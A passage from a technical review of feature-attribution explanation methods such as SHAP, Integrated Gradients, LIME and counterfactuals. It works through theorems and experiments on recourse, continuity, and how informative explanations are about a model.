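### Why a curve might lie on the diagonal

A method can appear to do no better than guessing in this experiment either because its scores lack the necessary information or because the rule used to interpret them discards it. The recourse rule, which answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold, fails even for linear models, because the score $w_j (x_j - b_j)$ has the wrong sign whenever the feature is below its baseline. With centred data and a zero baseline, this happens for about half the examples if the feature's distribution is symmetric.

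For example, let $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$, where both features have mean zero. With the mean as the baseline, the scores at $(1, 1)$ are $(2, -3)$, and both signs match the coefficients. At $(-1, -1)$ the scores are $(-2, 3)$, so both signs are wrong, although the model responds to changes in the features in the same way at both inputs. With a baseline of $(-2, -2)$, the minimum of the data, the scores at the two inputs are $(6, -9)$ and $(2, -3)$. The signs are now right at both because no input lies below the minimum.

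This may be why the minimum baseline did better, and why SHAP, which uses the training data as its baseline, did badly at recourse. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and in a linear model dividing the score by $x_j - b_j$ recovers the weight. The recourse curves therefore don't show how much of the failure comes from the nonlinear behaviour that the theorem relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that applied researchers use it, and the curves are good evidence against that practice. A fairer test of the scores would have included a second rule that divides each score by $x_j - b_j$.

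The problem with signs doesn't affect the spurious-feature task, which uses absolute scores. But those scores still depend on each feature's distance from the baseline, so an important feature gets a low score whenever its value is near the baseline.

The image results are harder to interpret because each feature is one pixel and the experiment samples only ten pixels per picture. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and IG with a black baseline gives them all a score of zero, so it can't rank them. As described, the procedure also makes half of the altered copies darker than black. For SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues used a faster approximation that blocks out groups of pixels, which may blur the differences between neighbours.

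The gradient's poor result on images is surprising, because a network's response to a change of up to 10% in one pixel should usually be close to linear, so the gradient should have the right sign nearly every time. Rounding error may be one cause. Bilodeau and colleagues report that for smaller changes, limited floating-point precision sometimes left the output unchanged. If rounding also affected some of the 10% changes, some of the recorded true answers would be arbitrary, and no method could do well on them.

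On tabular data, SHAP was estimated from 100 background examples and 500 feature combinations, and the sampling error pushes its curve towards the diagonal. LIME may also have been at a disadvantage because its formula, as printed, fits a linear model with no constant term, so the coefficients have to account for the level of the output as well as its slope. For a single feature with value 2 and a model that always outputs 10, the paper's settings give a coefficient of about 3.9, although the model ignores the feature.

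The samples are also small. With about ten features, 20 examples give roughly 200 decisions per network, of which about 40 should be positive in the spurious-feature task. The ten networks reuse the same 20 examples, so they don't add independent inputs, but they show whether a result depends on one training run. Attributions can vary a lot between runs. For networks trained on heart recordings, *Signal or noise?* found a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from networks with different random seeds. It relates this to implementation invariance, but networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions, so their attributions may rightly differ.

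### Other definitions of the right answer

The experiments define a correct attribution by how the output responds to small changes in one feature. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of test models with known correct scores, instead defines correctness relative to a baseline, usually zero, on the grounds that small changes miss a feature's full effect. The baseline standard favours methods that use the same baseline, and a method can meet it perfectly while giving a rejected applicant the wrong direction in which to change a feature.

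*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses a third standard, under which a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. If the noise is independent of the signal, $x_2$ has no association with the target. The gradient, $(1, -1)$, correctly describes the model's response but violates the standard by giving $x_2$ a non-zero score. SHAP, IG and LIME also give non-zero scores to such features, which statisticians call suppressor variables.

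Recourse and spurious features are questions about the model alone, so its response is the appropriate standard for them.

### Later tests on tabular data

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) compares a common way of plotting SHAP values with a heart-disease model's response to changes in age. The plot shows each patient's score for age against their age, and readers tend to take its shape as the effect of age on the prediction. But the prediction for one patient followed a very different curve as her age was varied. Changing her age can also change the scores of all her other features, which the plot for age doesn't show. Scores for exercise-induced angina, for instance, ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it.

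*φ-Table* (2025) tests whether features with large SHAP values have a clear direction of effect. It uses synthetic data with known feature roles, including two linear features, a symmetric curved one, an interacting pair and pure noise. Across 100 repetitions, it ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and fitted a linear model to the black-box outputs. The linear model recovered the signs of the linear features without error, but many other features that SHAP ranked highly had no clear direction. A high SHAP ranking is therefore not enough to advise someone to raise or lower a feature. The experiment doesn't measure recourse for individuals, because a symmetric curve such as $x^2$ has no overall direction but has a definite slope at almost every input.

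Averaging signed scores can introduce a further error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. For directional comparisons, it averages each feature's signed score over 2,000 held-out examples, with 100 training examples as the background. One of the two models it explains is linear, and for that model the average is

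$$w_j \big( \bar x_j^{\text{held-out}} - \bar x_j^{\text{background}} \big).$$

If the two sets come from similar data, the bracket is close to zero and its sign depends largely on sampling. The average can then have the opposite sign to the weight. The paper also reports how often individual scores share the majority sign, which shows how representative the average is but doesn't correct its sign.

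### Later tests on language models

Tests on language models usually remove words or sentences instead of raising or lowering a number. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random parts of the input are masked. They used 10,000 random masks per input and reported the statistic

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{predicted output} - \text{actual output})^2}{\sum (\text{actual output} - \text{average output})^2}.$$

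An explanation that reconstructs the model's outputs perfectly gets 1, and one that always predicts the average output gets 0. The tasks were classifying film reviews with DistilBERT and answering questions about longer texts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On long inputs, a method that includes interactions between words reconstructed the outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score, such as SHAP and LIME.

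Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the sentiment score is 1 with both "never" and "fails", −1 with only one of them, and 0 with neither (the numbers are invented). SHAP gives each of these two words a score of 0.5, so it predicts a sentiment score of 0.5 when one is masked, but the actual score is −1. Over the four possible masks, $R^2$ is −0.64, which is worse than always predicting the average. The best possible additive prediction has an $R^2$ of only 0.18, so choosing better single-word scores wouldn't solve the problem.

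*ProxySPEX* (2025) trained the methods on increasing numbers of masked examples and tested them on 1,000 other masks per input. The linear method, LASSO, stopped improving, while a method that models interactions kept improving. This is evidence that the limitation isn't only a lack of data. Both papers promote methods that model interactions, and both test on random masks. If every mask is equally likely, about half the input is missing on average, which is much further from the original text than the small changes in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

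A less demanding measure tests only whether scores rank the effects of removals correctly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sums the scores of the removed parts to predict how much less likely the original response becomes, then calculates the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, called the linear datamodeling score. In the "never fails" example, using the sentiment score in place of the response's likelihood gives a correlation of 0.33. SHAP predicts the largest drop when both words are removed, but removing just one lowers the sentiment score more. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the linear datamodeling score alongside a simpler test, which removes only the highest-scoring parts and measures the drop in likelihood. A method can pass the simpler test without predicting the effects of other removals.

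*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that completeness error was a poor guide to whether attribution rankings passed tests that delete or insert the top-ranked parts. This error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. The paper studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The rankings passed when the paper tested them under the same conditions it had computed them for, so they carried information about changed inputs that the completeness error did not show.

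The results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed part, as in the earlier comparison of IG baselines on photographs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with examples and theory, that this choice strongly affects how attribution methods rank in deletion and insertion tests. A method that predicts the effect of masking a word may therefore fail to predict the effect of replacing it with another word, which is often the change a user has in mind.

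## Why attributions that guide recourse must jump between nearby inputs

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method whose scores change gradually from one input to the next can, for every model, show every applicant how to get a better decision. Unlike the guessing theorem, this result is not limited to complete and linear methods.

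### Recourse sensitivity and robustness

Suppose a person with features $x$ is considering changing them to $y$. Fokkema and colleagues describe what she wants with a utility function $u_f(x, y)$, and she is satisfied if the utility reaches a threshold $\tau$. If she only wants to be accepted, and the model $f$ accepts anyone whose output is at least 0, the utility is $f(y)$ and the threshold is 0. If $f$ is her credit score and she wants it to rise by at least $\tau$, the utility is $f(y) - f(x)$.

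She can move at most a distance $\delta$, because nobody can double an income overnight, and she may be unable to change some features at all, such as her age. Let $T(x)$ be the set of all $y$ that she can reach and that would satisfy her. An attribution is *recourse sensitive* if, at every $x$ where $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

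In other words, if we read the scores as an arrow, it must point towards a change that works. This requirement is very weak. The arrow can have any length and point towards any change that works, and where no change works the scores can be anything.

An attribution is *robust*, in this paper's sense, if it is continuous in the input. The usual motivation is that similar people should get similar options. Many researchers want Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the scores can change. This property is stronger than continuity, so a proof that rules out continuity also rules out Lipschitz continuity.

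### The conflict along one feature

Suppose a model accepts when $|x|$ exceeds 1, and a person can change $x$ by at most 1.2. At $x = -0.5$, she can succeed by moving left a little more than 0.5, but moving right would take more than 1.5, so her score must be negative. At $x = 0.5$, only moving right succeeds, so the score must be positive.

A continuous score that is negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5 must be zero somewhere in between. A zero score means no change is recommended, but the model rejects everyone in between who stays put. All of them could be accepted if they moved, since moving left succeeds below 0.2 and moving right succeeds above −0.2. So wherever the zero falls, the recommendation there is wrong.

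The conflict depends on how far people can move:

| Largest move | Only left works | Either works | Nothing works | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1 to −0.2 | nowhere | −0.2 to 0.2 | $\phi(x) = x$ |
| 1.2 | −1 to −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | nowhere | impossible |
| 2.5 | nowhere | −1 to 1 | nowhere | $\phi(x) = 1$ |

If people can move at most 0.8, the score can pass through zero at a point where nobody can get out of the rejected interval. If they can move up to 2.5, everyone can get out by moving right, so the score doesn't need to change sign. The score has to jump when everyone can get out of the interval but some people can't cross it.

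For other goals, allowing larger moves doesn't help. Fokkema and colleagues use the example of $f(x) = x^2$ and a person who wants to raise the output by $\tau$. If $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, both directions work between −0.75 and 0.75, only left works below that, and only right works above it. However large $\delta$ is, only one direction works for people far enough from zero on either side. So adding one squared term to a linear model can be enough to cause the problem.

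The general theorem needs two mild conditions. There must be two output levels such that going from the first to the second satisfies the person and staying at the first does not. She must also be able to move both ways along some line segment longer than $\delta$. Then there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. To build it, we keep the output at the first level in the middle of the segment and let it rise to the second level near both ends. (The function printed in the proof needs a segment 1.75 times as long as $\delta$, but moving the two rises closer to the ends of the segment fixes this.)

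The second condition excludes some cases. If a feature can only increase, as age does, a constant positive score satisfies both requirements along that feature. If all the features are categorical, there is no line segment to move along, so continuity does not constrain the attributions.

### Arrows that could turn instead of shrinking

With two features, an arrow can turn from left to right through "up" without shrinking to zero. The proof rules this out by using a model that ignores every feature except the horizontal one, so following an arrow that points straight up does not change the output.

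Swinging the arrow can fail even when the model uses both features. Suppose the model accepts every point on or outside a circle of radius 1, and people can again move at most 1.2. Just inside the circle, reaching the far side takes a move of almost 2, so the arrow there can't point directly at the centre. This forces the arrow to make one full turn overall as we walk once around the circle. If we gradually shrink this walk to a point, the number of full turns can't change unless the arrow is zero somewhere. But on a tiny loop the arrows are all nearly the same, so they make no full turn. The arrow must therefore be zero somewhere inside the circle, even though a successful move exists from every point. Fokkema and colleagues prove this for movement limits from 1 up to 2, using the Poincaré–Bohl lemma, a generalization of the intermediate value theorem. Below 1, people at the centre can't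 reach the circle, and above 2, any direction works.

For people who can change only one feature at a time, the paper gives an exact condition for a continuous recourse-sensitive attribution to exist. It must be possible to sort everyone who has an option into groups, each with a single instruction such as "raise the first feature", so that no two groups with different instructions touch. The condition also includes a technical requirement about people who need no change.

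An attribution that guides recourse often cannot be continuous. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 1 on either of two features, and an applicant can raise only one of them, by up to 0.5. At $(0.7, 0.2)$ she has to raise the first feature, and at $(0.2, 0.7)$ the second. At $(0.7, 0.7)$ either works, so an applicant anywhere on the path of straight lines from $(0.7, 0.2)$ through $(0.7, 0.7)$ to $(0.2, 0.7)$ can get accepted. Somewhere on that path the instruction has to jump from the first feature to the second, because she can't raise a mixture of the two.

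### Where the common methods fail

For $f(x) = x^2$, SmoothGrad gives the score $2x$, because the noise it adds averages out. This score points the right way everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it is zero even though either direction would work. Nearby inputs are also affected if a user ignores scores smaller than $m$ in magnitude. If the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of the feature, she gets no usable advice on an interval at least $2m/K$ long. This minimum length grows as $K$ shrinks, so steadier scores leave more people without usable advice. Here $K = 2$, so with $m = 0.1$ the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05.

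The counterexample for IG is worse. The model is $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, the baseline is 0, and the person wants to lower the output. By completeness, the score is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Suppose she starts at $x = 2$ and can move by 1. Her score is −0.98, and the negative sign means she should move left, but doing so raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37. If a negative score meant moving right instead, the same failure would occur at $x = -2$.

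Dividing the score by $x - b$, as for linear models, fixes this second failure. The divided score is −0.49 at $x = 2$, so a user who reads it as a slope moves right, which is correct. It also works at $x = -2$. It still tends to zero as $x$ approaches 0, and the theorem guarantees that this happens at some input.

Fokkema and colleagues call IG "continuous by design", but this is true only if the model's gradient varies smoothly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros, IG's scores jump from about $(1, 0)$ to about $(0, 1)$ as the input moves from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$. IG may therefore violate both requirements on ReLU networks.

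The paper also tests LIME, SHAP, IG and SmoothGrad on 53 versions of a profile picture. The model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is high enough. One rejected picture has no contrast between the two. Darkening the background would get it accepted, but each method's saliency map gives every pixel the same score. LIME, given the person and the background as its two regions, assigns a large positive score. SHAP assigns a tiny negative one, and IG and SmoothGrad assign zero. Changing every pixel's brightness equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps shows how to get the picture accepted.

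The paper's formula for IG in this test omits the multiplication by the distance from the baseline, but the scores for this picture would be zero even if it were included. The model is again $x^2$, with the brightness difference in place of $x$. LIME fails on this picture, but the theorem does not imply that failure because LIME need not be continuous.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a person an alternative input that would get her the decision she wants, usually the nearest one. Subtracting her current features from that input gives one number per feature, so the result counts as an attribution under the theorem. When the nearest successful input is used, this attribution is always recourse sensitive. If that input is within reach, the attribution points to it. If it is out of reach, every other successful input is too, so there is no recourse to point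 to.

So counterfactual explanations cannot always be continuous. In the one-feature example, the recommended change is about 0.99 to the left for a person at −0.01 and about 0.99 to the right for a person at 0.01. In the circle example, the recommended change jumps at the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle.

Under weak conditions, jumps happen only where the nearest successful input is not unique. When the set of successful inputs is the same for everyone, a theorem of Erdős implies that such points have zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues argue that the jumps still matter, because everyone near one can find a similar person who got very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be every user.

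### Models for which both properties hold

There is no conflict if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. Every rejected person then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as her features change. This covers linear classifiers and also a model that accepts when $|x|$ is at most 1. The second model's counterfactual scores are 0.5 at $x = -1.5$ and −0.5 at $x = 1.5$, and they shrink to zero at the edges of the accepted interval. The conflict returns if the model instead accepts inputs outside that interval.

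Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to other goals, provided that the set of satisfying inputs changes continuously with $x$ and the nearest one is unique. In one of their examples, the model is $e^{b\lVert x \rVert}$, where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the distance from the origin, and the user wants to double the output. Every user should move directly away from the origin by $\ln 2 / b$. This advice is continuous only because the paper excludes the origin from the set of inputs. The exclusion helps users very little, since two people just either side of the origin still get opposite advice.

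Another way to avoid this problem is to explain the decision in terms of more abstract features. The circle model is linear in the squares $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so the advice to a person at the centre can be to increase either square, without specifying whether to raise or lower $x_1$ or $x_2$. This helps if she can understand the abstract feature and act on it.

### Attributions that list several options

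Fokkema and colleagues also suggest reporting a set of directions instead of one. In the one-feature example, the explanation could list the moves to both edges of the rejected interval:

$$\{-1 - x,\; 1 - x\}.$$

At $x = -0.5$ the two moves are −0.5 and 1.5, and at $x = 0.5$ they are −1.5 and 0.5. Both change continuously with $x$, and a person who can move 1.2 can always make at least one of them. If the explanation omits moves that are out of reach, some of the jump returns, because the option of moving right appears suddenly at $x = -0.2$. But moving left remains an option there, so the advice on either side of −0.2 overlaps.

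With more features, the list can get long. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proves robustness guarantees for sets of counterfactuals but finds that the number needed can be infinite, as it would be at the centre of the circle. It therefore reports a small, varied selection, so the guarantee holds only approximately. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a data point counts as an outlier, divides the input space into regions and returns at most one counterfactual from each, to give people real alternatives instead of a list of nearly identical changes.

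### Comparison with the guessing theorem

Fokkema and colleagues posted their paper in May 2022, seven months before Bilodeau and colleagues posted theirs. Fokkema's theorem covers every continuous attribution method, whether or not it is complete, but guarantees only that each method fails at some input, which may differ between methods. Bilodeau's guessing theorem covers fewer methods but applies at any input that meets its assumptions.

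The causes also differ. In the guessing theorem, the scores lack the information the user needs, whereas in Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, the attribution's designer may know the model perfectly and still be unable to express the advice as a single vector that varies continuously with the input. Counterfactual explanations avoid both results because they are neither complete nor, in general, continuous. Both results apply to marginal SHAP, which is complete and, whenever the model is continuous and bounded, also continuous.

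The two theorems also differ in how the user may read the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues allow any rule, while Fokkema and colleagues require the arrow itself to point the right way. The difference matters in the one-feature example. The score $\phi(x) = x$ is continuous, and a user who goes left when it is negative and right otherwise succeeds at every rejected input, including zero. Her action still jumps at zero, but the jump is in her rule instead of the scores.

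### Whether continuity is a fair demand

When the best action changes abruptly, the advice probably should too. The person at −0.01 should go left and the person at 0.01 should go right, and averaging their advice would tell both to stay where they are. Fokkema and colleagues want to avoid unnecessary jumps, but they say that providing recourse should take priority over continuity if the two conflict. That seems right for recourse. Continuity also doesn't ensure similar treatment, since a continuous score can still swing from one extreme to the other between −0.01 and 0.01.

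Stability is still a common standard. Sarpong and Commey list max-sensitivity, the most an attribution can change within a given distance of the input, among the established measures. They pair it with infidelity, the mean squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to random changes in the input. Smoothing an attribution lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. This does not avoid the theorem, because low infidelity does not imply recourse. For the model $|x| - 1$ at $x = 0$, with random changes equally likely in both directions, the score with the lowest infidelity is zero.

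A jump in the scores may also accurately describe the model. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that existing tests confuse faults in the attribution method with faults in the network, and proposes a measure meant to separate them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) instead changes the network, comparing training methods that make gradient-based attributions steadier. The method with the steadiest attributions, PAR, also reduced accuracy.

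Recourse sensitivity is also limited, because it places no requirement on the scores of people who have no way to succeed, and there may be many of them. In one test on lending data, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that 22.2% of rejected applicants could not change the decision by any action open to them, while 41.0% could do so by changing a single feature. Any list of scores that highlights features to work on would mislead the first group.

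Later work also questions the value of recourse. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, conclude from theory and experiments that offering recourse can harm a population as a whole and is "not reliably beneficial". König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that the advice may stop working if many applicants follow it and the lender retrains its model on the new data, because the decision boundary may move. So an attribution that points every applicant in the right direction today may still fail those who take months to act on it.

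## How much an explanation rules out about the model

The guessing and recourse theorems each start from a particular question a user might have. In an August 2025 preprint, Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether a user learns anything substantial about the model from an explanation, beyond the prediction she already has. They informally conjecture that a model with useful explanations at every input must be simple.

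### Comparing the models that remain

The user knows that the model $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$. The prediction at her input $x_0$ leaves the functions

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

She then receives an explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, which leaves only the functions that would also have given her that explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

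An explanation is trivial if it rules out nothing about the model beyond what the prediction already rules out. For example, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

Excluding a few functions isn't enough, because the rest may still include every kind of behaviour. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the sets by their Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs from the data and toss a coin for each one to give it a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1. Then find the function in the set $\mathcal{G}$ whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average the agreement over many draws:

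$$R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}_{x, \sigma} \sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i).$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A single function has complexity 0, because its expected correlation with random labels is zero. The set of constant functions between −1 and 1 falls in between. With two inputs, the random labels match half the time, and a constant can fit them perfectly. They differ the other half of the time, and every constant has zero correlation with them, so the complexity is 1/2.

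An explanation is *informative* if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

Take the linear models $f(x) = wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1, inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, and $x_0 = 0$. Every model outputs 0 at $x_0$, so the prediction rules out none of them. For one random input $x$, the best-fitting slope gives an agreement of $|x|$, so the complexity is the average of $|x|$, which is 1/2. The gradient is $w$, so knowing it rules out every other model and reduces the complexity to 0.

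A gradient explanation is not informative for decision trees. A decision tree splits the inputs by thresholds on single features until each input falls into a region, called a leaf, with a fixed output. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the splits, so a gradient of zero at $x_0$ excludes only the trees that split exactly there. The explanation is therefore non-trivial, but calling it uninformative matches the intuition that the user has learned nothing useful.

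### Bending a function near one point

Suppose the user knows only that the model is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. The gradient tells her that the slope at $x_0$ is $s$. Now take any function $g$ that fits the known prediction and the random labels but has some other slope $t$ at $x_0$. With one feature, we can correct the slope by adding a small bump:

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + (s - t)(x - x_0)\, e^{-(x - x_0)^2/\varepsilon^2}.$$

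The new function has the same output at $x_0$ and the required slope $s$. The bump is at most about $0.43\,|s - t|\,\varepsilon$ high. Even if the slope has to change by 100, a bump with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ changes the output by at most 0.043, and by less than $10^{-40}$ at a distance of 0.01. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the chance that a random input falls close enough to $x_0$ for the bump to noticeably change the output goes to zero. So $\tilde g$ fits the random labels as well as $g$ did, and learning the slope has not reduced the complexity.

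Günther and colleagues use the same kind of local change to prove that gradients are not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, any polynomial, or even any linear function with tiny wiggles added.

The gradient at $x_0$ is informative if there are limits on both the model's slope and how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, a straight line with the slope at $x_0$ predicts the output at a distance $h$ to within $\beta h^2/2$. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the slope could take any allowed value at $x_0$ and change immediately afterwards. The gradient is also informative for polynomials whose degree and coefficients have fixed limits.

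The definition only distinguishes informative from non-informative explanations, so it doesn't specify how small $\beta$ must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. When $\beta$ is zero, the gradient determines the model, and as $\beta$ grows, this information gradually disappears. Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so the condition need not reduce accuracy much. They add that the class of low-curvature functions is still quite complex.

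### SHAP scores and deep trees

SHAP needs a different proof because it depends on the model's outputs across the data, and a tiny bump near $x_0$ hardly changes those outputs. With $d$ features, the scores give $d$ equations for $2^d - 1$ unknown averages, one for each set of features that SHAP can leave at the baseline. Apart from the model's overall average output, these averages involve only points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. With two features, those points form a cross through $x_0$, and a random input has zero probability of landing on it if the features vary continuously.

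A sufficiently deep tree can therefore have the same prediction and SHAP scores as $f$ while fitting the labels perfectly. It copies $f$ in a very thin strip around the cross, which preserves the averages there. Around each random input, it has a tiny leaf that outputs that input's label. Everywhere else, it outputs a constant chosen to make the overall average correct. The complexity is 1 both before and after the explanation.

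(The proposition as printed covers every tree with outputs from −1 to 1, which is slightly too broad. If $f$ outputs 1 everywhere, the prediction and the scores together reveal an average of 1, and a function with that average must output 1 almost everywhere. The explanation is then extremely informative.)

The result also holds for additive models whose one-feature functions are deep trees, which is a problem for Enouen and Liu's advice to trust SHAP where an additive model fits well.

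SHAP is informative for shallow trees. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and if fitting the labels takes all of them, none are left for adjusting the average. Suppose a tree has a single split, the applicant's output is 0, and her scores add up to −0.1. By completeness, the average output is 0.1, so the other leaf must have a positive output, and she can conclude that the model gives nobody a negative output. She could not conclude this if the tree could have unlimited splits.

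Features that always move together can make SHAP uninformative even for a simple class of models. Günther and colleagues consider models that have a constant output in each cell of a known grid, for which SHAP is normally informative. They suppose that the two features are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal, and that the models have an average output of zero. Marginal SHAP also uses the outputs off the diagonal, so changing those can produce the desired scores without changing any prediction on the data.

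### What the measure leaves out

Rademacher complexity depends on the remaining function that fits the labels best, however contrived that function is. It is therefore a worst-case measure, like the specificity and sensitivity in the guessing theorem, and can give a poor score to explanations that people would find useful.

Anchors show this most clearly. An anchor is a rule, such as "savings below €100 and age under 26", that describes a box around the input in which most inputs get the same decision. Its precision is the share of inputs in the box that get that decision. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for any model class, because no function consistent with the anchor can fit the opposite label inside the box. An anchor with lower precision is not informative for deep trees, because their tiny leaves can hold the exceptions wherever the random inputs fall.

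An applicant given an anchor with a precision of 99% learns that 99 out of 100 people who fit the rule get the same decision, which is substantial information about the model. SHAP also reveals the model's average output, which the measure does not count as information for a class of deep trees. So Günther and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from explanations that fail the test. They prove only that such an explanation is compatible with a model that behaves arbitrarily on any finite sample of inputs.

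They also state that a set of explanations is non-informative if each one is. This holds for the gradient proof, since a function can be bent near many points as easily as near one, but it doesn't follow from the definition alone. Two explanations could each exclude one of two functions that differ only at isolated points. Excluding one function leaves the other, which is nearly identical, so the complexity stays the same, but excluding both can lower it.

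The framework is strong because it reveals a gap even though it assumes that the provider is honest and the software computes every score exactly. A developer debugging her own complex model therefore faces the same gap as an applicant who distrusts the lender.

### Explanations that hold across a neighbourhood

The perfect anchor is informative because it makes a claim about a whole region. A counterfactual explanation also does this if it identifies the nearest input that gets a different decision, because everything closer must then get the original decision. This is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Without a guarantee that the input is the nearest, the explanation only describes one more point, which a complex model can fit while behaving in any way elsewhere. In practice, the software searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so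 users get the weaker explanation.

Gradients can carry a similar guarantee. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that, within the radius, it changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. For a gradient, this limits the curvature near the input. Suppose the slope is 3, with $r = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$. Raising the feature by 0.5 must then raise the output by between 1.25 and 1.75. A known limit on the model's slopes is not enough on its own to make the gradient informative, but it is enough when combined with this guarantee.

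*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, which shares four of its six authors with the 2025 preprint, turns this idea into a document for users. Its loan example explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant learns from the card that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would get her the loan, and that higher savings would too, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. She also learns that a change in her job or number of dependants might change the decision.

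The paper proves that SHAP scores become informative when the provider certifies that they vary little across a region containing some of the data. A second result covers interactions between features, because stable scores can still mislead if they depend on other features. Suppose that within the region, each feature's score has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ once that feature's own value is fixed. Then an additive model reproduces the model $f$ there with a mean squared error of at most $d^2 \varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1.

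The SHAP card shows a doctor each feature's scores for a patient and similar patients, along with a band for how far the prediction changed when the software varied that feature. A wide band means that the scores don't show the feature's effect. The band adds information that comes from running the model on changed inputs, not from SHAP. The paper leaves testing whether the cards reduce misreadings to future studies.

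Users also have to trust whoever issues the guarantee. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who can't see inside the model but can collect its decisions and explanations for many inputs and check them for consistency. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this check needs, and shows that the number can be large.

### Explanations as local approximations

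Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how well an explanation can stand in for the model. They treat it as a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, that comes as close as possible to $f$ over a neighbourhood of the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

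Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, $\mathcal{Z}$ is a distribution of random changes $\xi$ to the input, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. They show that eight popular methods fit this formula and differ only in the changes they make and the mismatch they measure. These are five of them:

| Method | Changes to the input | What the simple model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | vanishingly small random noise | slopes |
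| SmoothGrad | random noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | scaling by a random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | setting random features to zero | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | outputs |

The methods often disagree about one prediction because they approximate the model in different places. Matching slopes never determines the constant in a linear model, which resembles the conflict over biases in ReLU networks. Some methods, including Grad-CAM, FullGrad and DeepLIFT, don't fit the formula.

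Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, 0, x),$$

the error that even the best simple model makes at its worst input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. The explanation is itself one of the simple models, so it must have an error that large at some input, and any neighbourhood that contains this input will do.

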